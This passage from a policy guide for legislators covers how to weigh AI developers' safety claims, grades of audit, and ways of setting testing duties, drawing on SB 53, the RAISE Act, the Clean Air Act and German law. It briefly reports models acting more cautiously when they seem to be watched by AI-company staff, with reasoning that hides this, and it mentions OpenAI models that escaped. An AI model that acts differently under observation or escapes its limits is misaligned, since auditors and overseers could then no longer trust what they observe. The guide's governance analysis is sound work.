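| A claim, with penalties for false ones | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| A claim without penalties that passes a paperwork audit | 85.5 | 25 | 77% |
| A claim without penalties that passes a thorough audit | 85.5 | 5 | 94% |

This is Bayes' rule, which is quicker to use with odds. The drafter starts with odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by the share of followers who would produce the evidence, divided by the share of non-followers who would. The claim multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the thorough audit by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. Together they give odds of 17.1 to 1, a probability of 94%.

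The most important assumption about the evidence is how easily a developer that does *not* follow the practice could produce it. If every follower published the claim, instead of 90% of them, the chance that a developer making the claim follows the practice would rise only from 64% to 67%. If 20% of non-followers published it, instead of 50%, that chance would rise to 82%. Similarly, an audit that let through half the non-followers instead of a tenth would lower the chance by 17 percentage points. When a company offers a document as proof, a drafter should therefore ask how hard it would have been for a careless company to write the same thing.

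The starting estimate also matters a lot, especially when the evidence is weak. After a bare claim, a drafter who began at 20% would reach only 31%, while one who began at 80% would reach 88%. After the thorough audit, they would be at 81% and 99%. Good evidence helps a legislature by bringing people with different suspicions closer together.

Penalties could also lead cautious lawyers to advise honest companies to publish less, an effect not included in the table. If the share of followers making the claim fell from 90% to 60% while the share of non-followers fell to 20%, a published claim would have a 75% chance of being true instead of 82%, and the drafter would have fewer true claims to read. The audit figures could also overstate how well audits work, because a company willing to publish a false claim may be better than average at fooling an auditor.

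The same method applies when a developer publishes nothing. In the first example, 10 followers and 50 non-followers publish nothing, so a silent developer has only a 17% chance of following the practice. Silence about the security of model weights is much weaker evidence, because even careful companies have reason to keep quiet about it. If only 30% of followers and 10% of non-followers published anything, a silent company would have a 44% chance of following the practice, only slightly below the drafter's starting estimate of 50%.

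### Grades of checking

Companies and officials use "reviewed" and "audited" for anything from a glance at some policies to months of inspection. A drafter needs to know which grade of checking a claim has had:

| Grade | What the checker can see | What the check can catch | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Nobody independent checks it | Contradictions between public documents | Anything unpublished |
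| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Staff skipping procedures | Problems that senior people prefer to ignore |
| Outside review of documents | Policies, organisation charts, minutes | Missing procedures | Procedures that exist only on paper |
| Outside review with access to staff and systems | Interviews, logs, the models themselves | Gaps between policy and practice, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, careful concealment |
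| Government inspection | Whatever a law or agreement allows | Concealment, if inspectors can compel answers | Whatever inspectors lack the time or skill to find |

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to the board, so the managers it checks have less power over it. Its work doesn't count as an audit in the sense used here, because the team isn't independent of the company. The findings can be very useful to directors, but they are much less useful to a drafter, since the company decides whether anyone outside sees them.

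The two grades of outside review differ mainly in the evidence they use. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks. It sorts the possible evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work. Technical evidence comes from the models, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

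For the outside-testing clause, structural evidence might show that a named manager is responsible for arranging testers. An approval email could show that the manager invited testers. Only logs or the testers themselves could show which version of the model the testers received and whether its safeguards were on.

Homewood and colleagues also describe a "minimalist" review that a company could choose. One of the four biggest accounting firms would look only at structural evidence, at no fixed interval, and the company would announce only that a review took place. This would be cheap and better than nothing, but it is close to the paperwork audit in the calculation. A company could accurately call either this review or a far more thorough one "independent".

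Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, and propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust the result. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They test several versions of it and see a limited number of internal documents, but largely take the company's word for the rest. At the second, they spend months interviewing staff, repeating a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, assuming the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors.

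The third level would last for years and cover every model, with records of computing power detailed enough to reveal a large undisclosed training run. The fourth would be strict enough to catch determined cheating, as inspectors try to do under arms control treaties. In January 2026, the researchers recommended that all frontier developers adopt the first level and that the most advanced soon adopt the second. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if serious investment began quickly.

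METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk has been counted among the first audits at the lowest level of one auditing scale. Two weeks of outside testing before a release would also reach that level at best. Such testing could reveal something important about the model being released, but very little about how the company handles its other models.

Government inspection comes last in the table because inspectors can have legal powers that a hired auditor lacks. Without those powers, inspection may be no stronger than a private review. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

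The public may also learn little about what inspectors find. In September, campaigners asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Confidential testing can still make models safer, and British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. But state legislators can't cite results that only federal officials have seen.

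Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, both because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. The argument is reasonable, though several of the researchers work for organisations that carry out assessments and would gain from demand for them.

Private audits may soon be more common. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that the six signatories of the White House accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. In January a drafter may be able to write that all six companies have hired auditors, but should not take this to mean that they have passed an audit.

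### What audits cannot do

An auditor can't verify a promise that has no definite content. If a company promises to "seek outside input where appropriate", the auditor must either write the rule for the company by deciding what "appropriate" means or report that nobody can tell whether the company kept its word. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of very vague commitments could become box-ticking exercises.

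One possible remedy is to turn each promise into controls, which are specific actions that a reviewer can check. For a promise to keep a model's safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it, a review of threats every quarter and a meeting after each new release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls. This works well if the controls are written sensibly. But a company that had promised outside testing "where appropriate" could choose as its control a meeting to discuss whether to invite testers, and then pass every year without inviting any.

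An auditor who confirms that a developer kept its commitments has not shown that those commitments were adequate. A developer that promises a two-day test and runs one has kept its commitment, even if finding the danger would have taken a month. Homewood and colleagues deliberately leave adequacy out of their proposal. ARI similarly complains that under SB 53 a company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does nothing about these risks, and then fully comply with that framework.

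Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own promises, but they acknowledge that no accepted set of criteria for frontier AI is detailed enough yet. Until someone sets such criteria, an auditor who declares a model "safe enough" is deciding how much risk is acceptable, a decision that belongs to the legislature.

AI audits also have technical limits that financial audits do not. Developers change their systems so often that a finding can be out of date within weeks. Models may also behave differently when there are signs that an expert is watching. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by the research group Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered people from AI companies more cautiously. The group's leader, Jacob Steinhardt,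 said that newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, which makes the effect harder to spot.

### Independence, expertise, secrets and cost

The usual objection to private auditing is that the company pays the auditor, who wants to be hired again. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. Partly in response to this concern, the accounting profession considers a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist AI auditors could meet those limits, because there are so few frontier developers. They suggest disclosing all financial ties, imposing waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and urgently finding ways to pay auditors without relying on the company they examine.

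Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore review safeguards it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but two developers could still keep the same promise with checks of very different quality.

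Auditors who work inside a company also risk losing their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. But he also says auditors need access to people more than to documents. Both points seem right, so auditors should probably spend time with staff but not stay for years. Rotating them would help, though each new team would have to be taught how the company works.

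Staff may also hold back when an outsider interviews them because they fear their managers or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. The company's lawyers may worry that a written finding could later help prove negligence. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting, whistleblower protection and clear instructions about what employees may tell a reviewer.

Few people have the expertise to audit AI developers. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm and rated the big accounting firms high on reviewing compliance and low on knowledge of AI, and groups such as METR the opposite. They suggest pairing the two. But a partnership would still rely on the same few specialists, many of whom have worked for a developer, own shares in one or may soon join one. After working on *Trust but Verify*, for instance, one of its writers moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers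 moved to OpenAI. If a law required thorough audits of every developer next month, most of the audits would be poor.

Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets, above all their model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure is not specific to reviewers, so it doesn't show that auditing is especially dangerous. Banks and cloud companies already let outsiders inspect their security. Developers can reduce the risk by making reviewers use monitored computers or a supervised reading room, recording which files they open, and splitting the work so that nobody sees everything.

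Auditors may eventually need less access to a company's systems. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running tests inside secure hardware that protects both the model and the test questions, though only on small systems not in commercial use. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's weights or infrastructure, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

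Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at their first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million a year at the two highest. They stress that these are loose guesses. The largest developers could easily afford the fees, which are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But the fees don't include staff time or any delay to a release, and some costs are the same for companies of any size, so they would burden smaller developers more.

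### Citing an unaudited document

Drafters will have to go on using unaudited documents, because for most practices nothing better exists. A few rules help to keep the legislative record accurate:

1. Attribute the claim to the company ("Developer A reports that outsiders tested the model").
2. Give the document's version and date, and keep a copy.
3. Record who checked the claim, who paid them and what they could see. "Independently reviewed" is too vague on its own.
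4. Cite the document to show that a practice exists or is feasible, not that it is enough.
5. Count a system card, a blog post and a chief executive's testimony as one source if they all repeat the same company's account.
6. Give more weight to admissions. A company has little reason to invent a failure, so OpenAI's statement that its models escaped is stronger evidence than a statement that its safeguards worked.
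7. Ask about the gaps, such as redactions, waived procedures and unpublished tests. If the company refuses to answer, record the refusal and its stated reason without treating it as proof of wrongdoing.

Under these rules, a drafter could not write that "developers already have their models independently tested" based on the system card and the laboratory's letter. The drafter could instead write in the notes to the bill: "Developer A reports in its system card of 3 March that an outside laboratory tested the model for two weeks before release and found no serious problems. The laboratory has confirmed the dates. Nobody independent of the developer has confirmed which version the laboratory received, or whether the developer commissioned other tests."

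## Setting how demanding the duty should be

An outside laboratory had access to one developer's model for two weeks. A drafter can't decide how many days the rule should require from that example alone, because two weeks may be longer than most developers allow and still too short to evaluate the model.

### Four possible levels

A drafter who works from industry practice can require what every developer already does, the average of what the best few do, what the best one does, or more than any of them does.

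A rule that requires only what every developer already does would stop companies from weakening their practices, since no company can rewrite a statute the way Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. Such a rule should also pass easily and could take effect at once, because no company would have to change. But the least careful company would set the level, so if a single developer admits no outside testers, the rule would require no outside testing.

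Setting the duty at the average of what the few best developers do would require most of the industry to do more, and several companies have already shown they can do roughly that much. One odd case or exaggerated claim would also distort an average less than it would distort a standard based on a single company. Developers with weaker practices will object that the leaders are richer, which is a fair point if the practice is expensive but a weak one if it mostly takes planning.

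The most careful developer's practice shows what level of care is possible, and where one bad release could hurt a great many people, it is reasonable to want every developer to match it. But that developer may have been lucky. If a marketing problem delayed its launch by a month, its testers may have had an extra month that nobody would plan for again.

A legislature may need to require more than any developer has committed to, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt available precautions, as Learned Hand said of tug owners. Company documents can't show that such a rule is workable, so the drafter would need experiments, evidence from government testers or experience from another industry.

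### The Clean Air Act's method

American law on toxic air pollution has used several of these levels for more than thirty years. Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set limits on hazardous pollutants that gave the public "an ample margin of safety". That required a risk assessment for each pollutant, which was especially hard for carcinogens with no known safe dose. The agency listed only eight pollutants in twenty years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). In 1990 Congress listed 189 itself and told the EPA to start from what the cleanest plants already achieved.

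The method is in section 112(d)(3) of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* as section 7412. It sets minimum standards, known as "floors", for each category of "source", meaning a plant or other fixed installation that emits the pollutants:

- A new source must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source does in practice.
- In a category with 30 or more existing sources, the floor for those sources is the average that the best-performing 12% achieve, counting only sources for which the EPA has emissions information.
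- In a category with fewer than 30, the floor is the average of the best five for which the EPA has, or could reasonably obtain, that information.

In the larger categories, the EPA leaves out plants that have only recently reached the strictest known rate, so a new record does not immediately raise everyone's minimum. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, explained in a case about large boilers that the floor is stricter for new sources than for existing ones. That makes sense, since it is usually cheaper to design a control into a new plant than to add it to an old one.

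The EPA does not consider cost when it sets a floor, but does when it decides whether sources could achieve stricter standards. According to *Sierra Club v. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, these "beyond-the-floor" standards can require plants to outperform the current best. For smaller sources, the EPA may instead choose a laxer standard with no floor, based on generally available methods.

The floors are based on what plants actually emit, and courts have enforced that strictly. In the D.C. Circuit's *Northeast Maryland Waste Disposal Authority v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), environmental groups challenged limits for small waste incinerators under a related provision with nearly identical wording. The EPA had averaged the strictest 12% of the limits in state permits, and where too few plants had permits, it had assumed emissions with no controls. It said it believed the permits reasonably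 reflected the best plants' performance. The court sent the floors back because the agency had not explained that belief and because there was evidence that incinerators routinely emitted much less than their permits allowed.

Like those permits, an AI developer's framework records what the company is supposed to do. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures in a draft of the EU code. Their mapping is a good guide to which practices are common on paper, but they did not present it as a guide to what the law should require. A drafter who averaged those passages would repeat the EPA's mistake, possibly with a worse result, because the incinerators did better than their permits, while a developer could do better or worse than its framework.

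The EPA also lost when it tried to make the floors easier to meet. It had based limits for hazardous waste burners on what every plant using the best technology could achieve. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the floors had to reflect what the best performers did achieve. *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency* quotes an earlier opinion by Judge Williams, who noticed a paradox in the Act's use of both "achieved" and "achievable." If local conditions make the floor prohibitively expensive for one plant, then what the best plants have "achieved" is not "achievable" for that plant. The EPA can ease the problem by setting separate standards for different classes, types and sizes of plant. An AI law could similarly set separate standards for a developer with thousands of staff and one with fifty.

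The distinction between new and existing sources is harder to apply to AI. If the "source" is the model, every model awaiting release is new, and all developers would have to match the best one. If it is the company, new companies would face a stricter rule than established ones, which would protect the incumbents. The distinction was meant to account for the cost of refitting old plants, which has little to do with either case, so a drafter should probably leave it out.

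### Twelve developers and a number of days

In a hypothetical example, twelve developers report giving outside testers 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20 and 30 days with a model before release. The drafter asks for proof, but nobody can confirm the claims of 20 and 30 days, so the table also shows the results without them.

| Possible level | All twelve claims | Without the two unverified claims | Developers below the all-claims figure |
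|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 days | 0 days | 0 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 8 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Average of the best five | 16.2 | 8.2 | 10 |
| Best | 30 | 14 | 11 |

The same twelve claims could therefore support a minimum testing period of anywhere from zero to 30 days. A 16.2-day minimum would require ten of the twelve developers to test for longer, including three of the five whose practice produced that figure.

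The average of the best five has the advantage that careless companies can't pull it down. If three more developers with no outside testing joined the group, the mean would fall to 6.4 days and the median to 3, but the average of the best five would stay at 16.2.

The average is much more sensitive than the median to false claims at the top. Dropping two claims nearly halves the average but lowers the median by only a day. A drafter with limited time should therefore check the longest claims first. The Clean Air Act's wording for small categories is a useful model, because it covers information that the EPA "could reasonably obtain" as well as what it already has. Before dropping the 30-day claim, the drafter should at least write to that developer's testers. If they and the 20-day developer's testers confirm the two periods, the rule will require eight days more than it would have without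 those claims.

However, drafters would be wrong to copy the number five without considering how many developers the law covers. With twelve developers, five is sensible, because 12 per cent would be only 1.44 and the rule would depend on one or two companies. But if the law covered only the five largest developers, the "best five" would be all of them, and the careless ones would still lower the average. The best two or three might then be a better choice.

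Days of access may not be comparable either. One developer's 30 days might consist of ordinary customer access, while another's five days might include a version with its safeguards off and engineers available to answer questions. A drafter could set separate levels for time and for access, much as the EPA sets a separate floor for each pollutant. But if the drafter combines the longest period from one company with the deepest access from another, the rule may require more than any company has provided. It could still be a good rule, as long as the drafter presents it as going beyond current practice.

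### How many days are enough?

The twelve developers' figures don't show how much testing time is enough. All twelve may have stopped too early, or the one that allowed 30 days may have needed only 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little other evidence on how well such practices work in the real world.

The drafter doesn't know how quickly testers find serious flaws. Suppose a model has one dangerous flaw, and each day the testers have the same chance, *p*, of finding it if they haven't already. The chance that they find it within *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

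| Length of testing | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 41% | 10% |
| 8 days | 57% | 15% |
| 16 days | 81% | 28% |
| 30 days | 96% | 45% |

The testers would need 29 days in one case and 149 in the other to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, but a survey of what developers do would give the same results in both cases.

Real testing is less regular than this. Testers usually find the easy flaws first, so the daily chance of finding another probably falls as they go on. Their records could supply better evidence than the survey. A legislative committee could ask on which day testers found each serious flaw. If they were still finding them on the last day, the test period was too short. If they found none after the first week, more time would probably have added little, unless they had run out of ideas.

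The voluntary 30-day window in the American executive order of June 2026 would be a poor guide to how long biologists need, because it concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. The window was 90 days in earlier drafts of the order, so 30 looks more like a compromise than an estimate of what testers need. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed the testing framework, which was still voluntary.

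A drafter could instead base the duty on expected harm, which is a harm's size multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion in damage therefore counts the same as a 1 in 10 chance of $100 million. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier needs. A system in a low tier might need a week of outside testing, and one in a high tier several months, whatever other companies do.

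This approach is more logical because it starts with what the public is trying to avoid, but it depends on estimates that hardly anyone can make with confidence. The EPA listed only eight pollutants in twenty years because it waited for such estimates.

In 1990, Congress chose to use both approaches in turn. The EPA first sets a standard based on the best plants' performance. Within eight years, it must check whether the remaining risk leaves an ample margin of safety, and tighten the standard if not. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA must eliminate cancer risks above 1 in 10,000, need not act on those below 1 in a million, and has discretion in between. The EPA has to check the remaining risk only once, but it must review the available technology at least every eight years.

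That sequence would suit an AI law well, but eight years would be far too long because a developer such as Anthropic can revise its safety policy several times in one year. Someone would also have to choose the AI equivalent of 1 in 10,000, since a survey of developers can't provide that figure.

A more basic problem with borrowing from section 112(d) is that it governs pollution that plants emit routinely. Congress wrote separate provisions on accidents after a chemical release at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Plants that hold large amounts of the most dangerous substances must prepare risk management plans that include a worst-case scenario, and their owners have a general duty to design and maintain a safe facility. EPA guidance tells owners to follow relevant industry codes, but also to look for dangers specific to their own plant and to learn from accidents elsewhere.

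The gravest AI risks are more like the Bhopal chemical disaster than like a factory's daily smoke. Regulators cannot set a standard by counting each developer's catastrophes over a year and averaging the five best results. Industry practice can still supply a minimum for testing, as industry codes do for chemical plants, but a developer that meets the minimum may have a danger specific to it that the minimum does not cover.

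### What "state of the art" means

A drafter can require developers to meet the state of the art instead of fixing a number. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept this standard for several central tasks, including model evaluations. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter*, they also commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The code defines the term as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". Neither the code nor the AI Act explains how to determine whether a method is at the forefront, or who decides when experts disagree.

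In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a joint memo from the think tank The Future Society and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue that developers' practice alone can't determine the state of the art. A method can become "best practice" because developers accept it, but to count as state of the art it needs support from a wider community that includes academics, civil society and independent specialists. That support could come from peer review, reproduction of a result or a structured survey of experts. Anyone can propose an advance, including people who have never worked for a developer.

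The memo offers three criteria for judging a proposal, which it bases on precedent in EU law:

- Availability means that developers can technically adopt the measure now. A company may keep some details secret if publishing them would be dangerous or would make the method less effective.
- Proportionality means that the measure strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden. Where risks are high or uncertain, a more demanding measure can be justified even at greater cost.
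- Verifiability means that independent people can check the claims made for the measure. Its methods must be documented and any test results reproducible.

The invented developer with the unconfirmed 30 days would have difficulty meeting this standard. If the 30 days happened, the practice is available, but nobody can verify it, and nobody has shown that testing for 30 days finds enough extra flaws to justify the delay. Suppose a university published a method that finds as many flaws in ten days, and two other laboratories reproduced the result. That method could be state of the art even if none of the twelve developers used it, in which case an average of their current practice would not reflect it.

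According to The Future Society's summary, the memo would have the EU's AI Office, which oversees the code, apply these criteria. The office would watch for gaps in current methods, collect evidence through secure channels, and decide which measures qualify. On contested claims, it could consult the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes as supporting the enforcement of the AI Act. It would then list the accepted measures in a public register, with restricted access to sensitive details.

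The register is the most useful of these ideas for a drafter, because it would give developers and officials one place to look. But it would be only as good as the experts behind it. Marta Ziosi, who also co-wrote the memo, and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier risks. On many questions, the AI Office might find a strong minority view, two weak studies and no agreement. Proportionality also involves a political choice, because whether another week of testing is worth the delay depends partly on how much risk the public will accept.

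### Three grades in German law

German law has long distinguished between several standards of this kind. In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a farmer living within a mile of a planned nuclear power station challenged its permit. The station was to be a fast breeder, a new type of reactor that uses plutonium. The Atomic Energy Act required a licensee to take every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous reactor.

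The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. In doing so, it compared three phrases that a legislature can use to make a safety rule keep up with technology:

| Standard | What officials must find out | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practitioners think | Lags behind new technology |
| State of the art | What leading technology can do, even without general recognition or long use | Facts are harder to establish |
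| Existing scientific knowledge and technology | What current science shows to be necessary | The most demanding to keep up with |

The Court held that the strictest of these required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, though not necessarily zero. The worse the consequences would be, the lower the probability had to be. Parliament could let officials decide how much remaining risk was acceptable, because officials were better placed to keep adjusting the safety measures.

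In the invented case, generally recognised rules might require about the median of five days. The German state of the art might require 14 or 20 days if those developers could show good results, even though few others had followed them. Existing scientific knowledge could require more than 30 days, or a method that no developer uses. These are only rough equivalents, but they show how much the duty can depend on a phrase many readers would skip over.

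The same term can also refer to different standards. In the EU code, "state of the art" covers the forefront of research as well as technology, so it is closer to Germany's strictest grade than to the German grade with the same English name. The availability criterion in the Future Society memo makes the standard somewhat less strict by excluding measures that developers can't yet adopt. A drafter who borrows the phrase should define it in the bill.

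### Can companies comply with a standard that moves?

Companies reasonably want to know what the law requires before they spend money on obeying it. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis of the EU code by the think tank interface, describes how rules that are too specific go out of date, while rules that are too vague leave companies unsure what compliance means.

Suppose a developer's outside testers finish their work on 1 March, using the best methods then known. On 5 March a university publishes a better method, and on 10 March the developer releases the model. If the law requires only "state-of-the-art testing before release", a lawyer could argue either that the developer complied or that it didn't. A cautious developer might repeat the whole test, while a careless one would release the model and hope nobody complained.

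The German court answered that people must tolerate some legal uncertainty when the alternatives are an impractical rule or no rule. It thought rigid requirements would be "regression at the expense of safety". This reasoning is persuasive for technology that changes quickly, but the court was considering a system of licences. Officials had to decide whether the power company's plans met the vague standard before it could operate its reactor. An AI developer that needs no licence may learn what "state of the art" meant only when a regulator accuses it of falling short.

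A register would remove much of the uncertainty if the law tied each duty to a date. The developer in the example could be judged by the methods listed on the day its testing began, and the university's discovery would apply to the developer's next model. This would cause some delay, the same weakness the German court saw in generally recognised rules. For a very serious discovery, the regulator would need the power to add an entry that applied at once.

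A fixed number of days has the opposite problem. Every company would know how to comply with "eight days", but a developer could give testers eight days with outdated tools and learn very little. The two kinds of rule work better together. In the invented case, the drafter could require at least eight days, which is the verified average of the best five, rounded down, and also require testers to use the methods on the register, even if that takes longer. If the testers involved later confirmed the 20-day and 30-day claims, the regulator could raise the minimum to 16 days. The regulator could also raise the minimum without any change in industry practice if testers' records showed that they were still finding serious flaws on the eighth day.

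## Choosing the legal form and writing the text

The drafter has a provisional level for the outside-testing duty, at least eight days with up-to-date methods, and must now choose its legal form. A legislature can require developers to publish and follow their own rules, as California and New York have done. It can write the duty into the statute itself, as Illinois did with outside audits. Or it can state a broad duty and leave the detail to a code of practice, as the EU did.

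### Making companies keep their own promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

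A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, outside assessment and the company's own use of its models. With each new model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Nearly all of this resembles what the leading companies already did, including the paperwork, since a developer can meet the summary requirement by putting the summaries in its system card.

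Legislators drew on that practice in the bill's opening findings. They wrote that the major developers have already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting is neither consistent nor sufficient, so reporting must be mandatory. This is a fair use of precedent because it describes what developers already do. If the major developers can publish a framework, another company with $500 million in revenue probably can too, and the legislators don't claim that the existing frameworks are good enough.

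The main gain is that developers can now be penalized for breaking their promises. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that departs from its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. False or misleading statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this law, the argument over OpenAI's missing risk tiers would mostly have been about the company's reputation.

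The weakness is that the company chooses what to promise. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, acknowledges that the bill sets no particular standards and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

A developer can also weaken its promises. It must publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but the law doesn't require it to publish before the change takes effect. For up to a month, the public could be reading a promise the company has already dropped.

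The $1 million penalty is small for the companies it covers. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million. Trade groups still objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Their objection was reasonable for late or incomplete documents, but a grace period should not cover misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An earlier plan for the bill had included a 30-day grace period for only the least serious violations.

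Anthropic supported SB 53 because the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Anthropic told the committee that without such a law, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure. Five months after the governor signed the bill, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, largely because of competition. SB 53 was in force by then, but it lets a developer weaken its framework as long as the developer publishes and explains the change.

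New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up very similar to California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. According to CSIS, the final version uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue. New York dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models, a duty to use outside evaluators, and protections for whistleblowers. Its reporting rule is stricter than California's, giving developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

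### How California's audit duty came and went

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes it at length. The experts favoured transparency but warned that developers can disclose only what they know and cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology on their own. They wanted outsiders to assess the risks too, because outsiders are numerous, have varied backgrounds and can be independent. They distinguished these "third parties" from "second parties", who are contractors working for the developer.

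On 7 July, about three weeks after that report, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law. CSIS describes it as a recommendation to legislators at any level of government that would apply only to the largest developers. Of the nine texts CSIS compared, only this one had no measures to protect model weights. The proposal mentioned a revenue threshold of $100 million, and by the hearing on 16 July SB 53's author had agreed to add that figure to the bill. Legislators later raised it to $500 million.

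The expert report had advised against thresholds based on developer size, since a small company could build a dangerous model. Trade groups quoted that advice in their objections, but California's SB 53 kept its $500 million revenue threshold. One company had suggested the threshold, and New York and Illinois adopted it after California did, so its use in all three states doesn't show that their legislatures reached the same view independently.

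The July amendments would also have required an independent auditor to check every year from 2030 whether a large developer had followed its safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. The delay would have given the small auditing industry about four years to grow. Another clause would have required developers to publish how long outside testers had with a model before release, how much access they got, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer put on their work or on what they could disclose.

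By September legislators had removed the audits, which the committee lists among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. They had also shortened the detailed clause on testers to "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. An outside tester who reports a danger therefore lacks the protection that SB 53 gives to some employees.

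The objection that there were too few auditors doesn't apply to the clause on testers, since a developer already knows how many days it gave the testers. That clause is close to what the drafter needs and is worth trying again.

| Bill | Duty to use outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Independent audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act | In the first version | Absent from the signed text |
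| California SB 53 | Audits from 2030, added in July 2025 | Removed by September 2025 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Developers disclose whether they used outsiders | Not yet law in June 2026 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Mandatory | Early stages in June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026 |

### The Illinois audit

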